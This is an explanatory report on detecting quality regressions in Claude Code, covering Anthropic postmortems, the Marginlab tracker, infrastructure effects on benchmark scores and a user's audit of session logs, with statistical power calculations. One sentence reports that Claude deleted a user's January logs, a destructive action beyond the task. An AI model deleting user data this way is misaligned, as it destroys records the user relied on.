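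Anthropic's benchmarks and spot checks missed the problems users were reporting. According to the postmortem, this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result still passes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

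Most pass-rate tests would have missed the problem anyway because it affected so few requests. Users tended to stay on one server, so if 0.8% of requests were affected, roughly 0.8% of runs were too. Even if all of those runs had failed, the pass rate would have dropped by less than one percentage point. With 50 runs a day, the chance that at least one reaches a wrong server on a given day is about 33%.

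A test for a specific symptom can be far more sensitive. Suppose Thai characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000 and a fault raises that to one in 1,000. A check of 5,000 answers will find at least one case 99% of the time if the fault is present and 5% of the time if it isn't. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, though someone has to think of a symptom first. Anthropic also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where routing faults occur.

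### The Marginlab tracker

Marginlab, a company with no ties to model developers, built a public tracker in response to the postmortem. It runs Claude Code once a day on 50 programming tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, almost the same design as the booking operator's. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* reports that the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code. This keeps the test close to what users experience, but an alarm can't show whether the harness or the model service changed. Running the same tasks on an older release as well would help to separate the two.

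At the end of January 2026, the tracker showed a statistically significant fall in the agent's pass rate over the past month, from a baseline of 58% to 54% across 655 runs. A user posted the result on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where it drew hundreds of comments.

If the baseline is exactly 58%, the standard error of the new score is √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 points. The fall is then 2.07 standard errors, just above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. But Marginlab estimated the baseline from runs too, so whether the fall is significant depends on the error in that estimate and on what else varied.

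| Assumptions | Standard error of the fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss runs, baseline known exactly | 1.9 points | 0.04 |
| Coin-toss runs, baseline from another 655 runs | 2.7 points | 0.14 |
| Fixed tasks, baseline from another 655 runs | 1.6 points | 0.01 |
| The same, with day effects of 3 points | 2.0 points | 0.04 |

The last two rows use within-task variance because the tracker repeats the same tasks. They assume a value of 0.08, the middle of the range calculated earlier for the coding agents tested by Bjarnason and colleagues. If they used the coin-toss formula instead, the baseline would need about 6,500 runs, or more than four months of daily tests, before its own error was too small to affect the verdict.

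So there was probably some decline, but the evidence is weaker than "significant" suggests. The tracker also tests daily, weekly and monthly scores every day, which raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. Under the coin-toss formula, detecting a fall from 58% to 54% with 80% power would take about 2,400 runs, or 48 days, on each side of the comparison. With a within-task variance of 0.08, it would take about 800 runs, or 16 days, on each side.

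In the Hacker News thread, ofirpress, a co-author of the original SWE-bench, said that much of the movement in the tracker's results could come from running only 50 tasks once a day. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. In another Hacker News thread, the tracker's author agreed that the daily intervals were "quite large and not super useful" and said that 50 daily runs cost $100 to $150 at API prices. The recommended design has at least 30 times as many runs, so it would cost at least $3,000 a day.

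Running many repeats each day would give a much more precise score for that day but would not remove differences between days. For a tracker with a limited budget, a longer baseline and weekly totals seem a better use of money than many repeats on one afternoon.

The co-author also named overloaded servers as a source of variation, and other commenters objected that poor service under load was exactly what the tracker should measure. One of them usefully distinguished requests that an overloaded service refuses from those it silently answers less well. Counting a refusal as a failed task exaggerates the harm, because the user will wait and try again. A failure caused by a silently worse answer should count, since the user has no way of knowing that the service has degraded.

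#### Whether a two-day fault can explain a month's fall

Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that a fault had entered the harness on 26 January and that Anthropic had rolled it back on 28 January. He didn't say in that comment what the fault was or how much harm it did.

A fall of four points over 655 runs amounts to 26 extra failures. If the fault caused all 26 and affected two daily tests, or 100 runs, the agent must have passed only about 32% of those runs. If it affected three daily tests, the pass rate on those days must have been about 41%. Either drop would have exceeded the tracker's daily threshold of 14 points. A more moderate fault that cut the pass rate by ten points on three days would have lowered the monthly figure by 2.3 points.

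The harness fault alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall unless the agent nearly stopped working on those days. It could explain part of the fall, with chance or an earlier change responsible for the rest. Marginlab could check this by recalculating the score without 26 to 28 January.

### How computing resources alter coding scores

The machines that run the tests can also change a score. A week after the Marginlab alert, Anthropic published measurements of this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The cause was the container in which the agent works, which is part of the environment.

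Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system treated the recommendation as a hard limit and shut down any container that exceeded it, even briefly. The benchmark's official leaderboard used a more lenient system. Anthropic noticed the difference because its scores did not match the leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing for reasons mostly unrelated to the model.

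The engineers then ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under strict enforcement, which is often more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

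Anthropic attributes the rise in the success rate mainly to the fall in infrastructure errors, but the success rate did not rise in proportion to that fall. Between strict enforcement and three times the resources, errors fell by 3.7 points while the success rate did not change significantly, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points, because agents could use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. With little memory, the container crashes before these models have written any code, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

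This complicates the common practice of discarding crashed runs. If an agent passes 60% of its runs and 5.8% crash, dropping the crashed runs raises the score to 63.7%. That would be fair if crashes happened at random, but here most of them happened in runs that were already failing. The operator should report the score with and without crashed runs and track the crash rate separately.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten samples each. If the within-task variance was the same as for the earlier coding agents, that gain is only about two standard errors, although scores also rose steadily with memory.

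An agent's score could therefore drop by several points when a company moves its daily tests to a cheaper cloud server, even if the agent hasn't changed. Anthropic recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. It also recommends treating leaderboard gaps below 3 points with suspicion unless the set-ups match. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits, and has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version.

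### The three harness changes of spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in March 2026. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes to the software around the model.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Older reasoning deleted after an idle hour, with a bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
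| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Lower effort makes the model think for less time before it acts. Anthropic chose it because long thinking could make the program appear frozen, and its tests showed only a slight loss of ability. Most users stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, it did so again at every later turn of that session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. Code reviews, automated tests and internal use all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

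The length limits were 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested them internally for several weeks and found no loss. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic doesn't report the number of runs or a margin of error. If the engineers tested many lines on many evaluations, a few drops of that size could occur by chance, but a matching drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation.

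Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Anthropic says that early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first.

Marginlab's tracker also showed no problem on 6 April, when the lower effort and the deletion bug were both active. The user StanAngeloff noted that day, in *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, that its status was "Nominal". The tracker was testing Opus 4.6 by then. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change counted as significant only if it reached about 13.8 points in a day's 50 runs, 4.8 points in 350 runs or 2.3 points in 1,400.

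These thresholds seem to leave out the error in the baseline. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so Marginlab could have had at most about a month of results before 4 March. With 1,400 runs on each side, the coin-toss formula puts the threshold at 3.7 points. "Nominal" meant only that the tracker had not found a large fall, so it could easily have missed a loss of one or two points from the lower effort.

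Outages could also have affected the scores. Anthropic's *Opus 4.6 elevated rate of errors* (2026) records an 83-minute failure on 16 April, the day the length limits took effect, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.6* (2026) records another problem on the night of 19 April. Someone who ran a daily test during the first failure would have seen a very bad score caused by the outage, and could have blamed the length limits instead.

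### Stella Laurenzo's audit of session logs

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD, filed a complaint based on records of real work instead of a benchmark. She used 6,852 Claude Code session files from work on one compiler from January to March, with 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that the number of files the agent read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, starting in mid-February. Reading fewer files before an edit makes an agent more likely to break something it hasn't seen.

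The audit blamed a feature that hid the model's reasoning from users. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) recounts that the bad measurements pointed to 8 March, about when the share of hidden blocks rose from 41.6% to 58.4%. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the feature changed only what users saw, not how much the model thought.

The postmortem supports part of the audit. Claude Code did get worse in March, partly because of changes to its reasoning. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, four days before the date in the audit, and the bug of 26 March removed reasoning from some sessions. But Anthropic did not name the hiding of reasoning as a cause, and none of its three changes can explain a decline that began in mid-February.

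The wrong diagnosis shows that a matching date is weak evidence when software changes this often. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, so almost any date is close to a release.

The February decline may have come from the arrival of Opus 4.6 that month. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared 2,837 of Christie's own tasks and found that the new model made 44% more tool calls per task than Opus 4.5 and wrote 2.5 times as many tokens. Like the audit, the study covers one person's tasks, which change over time, and only 21 of its 529 statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, it shows that a new model can change an agent's behavior even when nothing is broken. The decline may also have come from Laurenzo's project reaching a stage that needed less reading.

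The baseline was weak too. Ben Vanik analyzed the data and had Claude write it up as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). He notes there that Claude had deleted his January logs, which held most of his work, so only summaries of that month remained. Calls from one project are also not independent, so 234,760 tool calls are weaker evidence than the same number of independent calls would be. Chance is still a poor explanation for a fall as large as 6.6 to 2.0, but the number of calls doesn't rule out a change in the work itself.

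### What each method would have caught

The table shows how a daily test of 50 fixed tasks would have performed on six of the faults. The last column gives the smallest average fall the test would detect 80% of the time, assuming a within-task variance of 0.08, an exact baseline and no day effects. Real tests would do worse, especially on the short faults.

| Fault | Runs while it lasted | Smallest detectable fall |
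|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, August 2025 | 1,500 | 2.0 points |
| Corrupted output from Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 100 | 7.9 points |
| Harness fault, January 2026 | 100 | 7.9 points |
| Lower default effort, March 2026 | 1,700 | 1.9 points |
| Deleted reasoning, March 2026 | 750 | 2.9 points |
| Length limits, April 2026 | 200 | 5.6 points |

The lower default effort is the best candidate for detection by a CUSUM because it affected ordinary tasks and lasted nearly five weeks. If it lowered the pass rate from 55% to 52%, a CUSUM designed to detect that drop, with one false alarm a year, would take about a month to raise an alarm if it treated all tasks as equally hard. The alarm would come in early April, just before Anthropic reversed the change. If the CUSUM instead scored each result according to the task's normal pass rate, the delay would fall to about two weeks.

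Token counts would probably have revealed the lower effort much sooner. If output tokens per run have a standard deviation of half their mean, a 20% cut is 2.8 standard errors on the first day's 50 runs. Marginlab's tracker records tokens, running time and tool calls alongside the pass rate, but it bases its degradation status on the pass rate.

An ordinary suite would not have caught the deletion bug however many times it was repeated, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour and benchmark tasks run without a break. The table's figure of 2.9 points is irrelevant to such a suite because the bug would not have lowered its score. One task with a pause of more than an hour would have triggered the bug, and a program that checked whether each request still contained the earlier reasoning could have detected it in a single session. The equivalent test for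 the booking agent would have a customer ask for a flight, leave for more than an hour and then return to pay.

The length limits lasted only four days, too short for a daily test to detect a three-point loss, so they had to be caught before release. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, a comparison with and without the limits needs about 1,400 runs on each side for a fixed suite, or about 4,200 under the coin-toss formula. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and will release riskier changes gradually.

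Testing a second agent alongside Claude Code, with its own fixed harness and calling the same model through Anthropic's API, could have narrowed down the cause in both episodes. In spring 2026, the API was not affected, so the second agent should have kept its score while Claude Code's fell. In August 2025, the faults were in the servers behind the API, so both agents would have been exposed to them.
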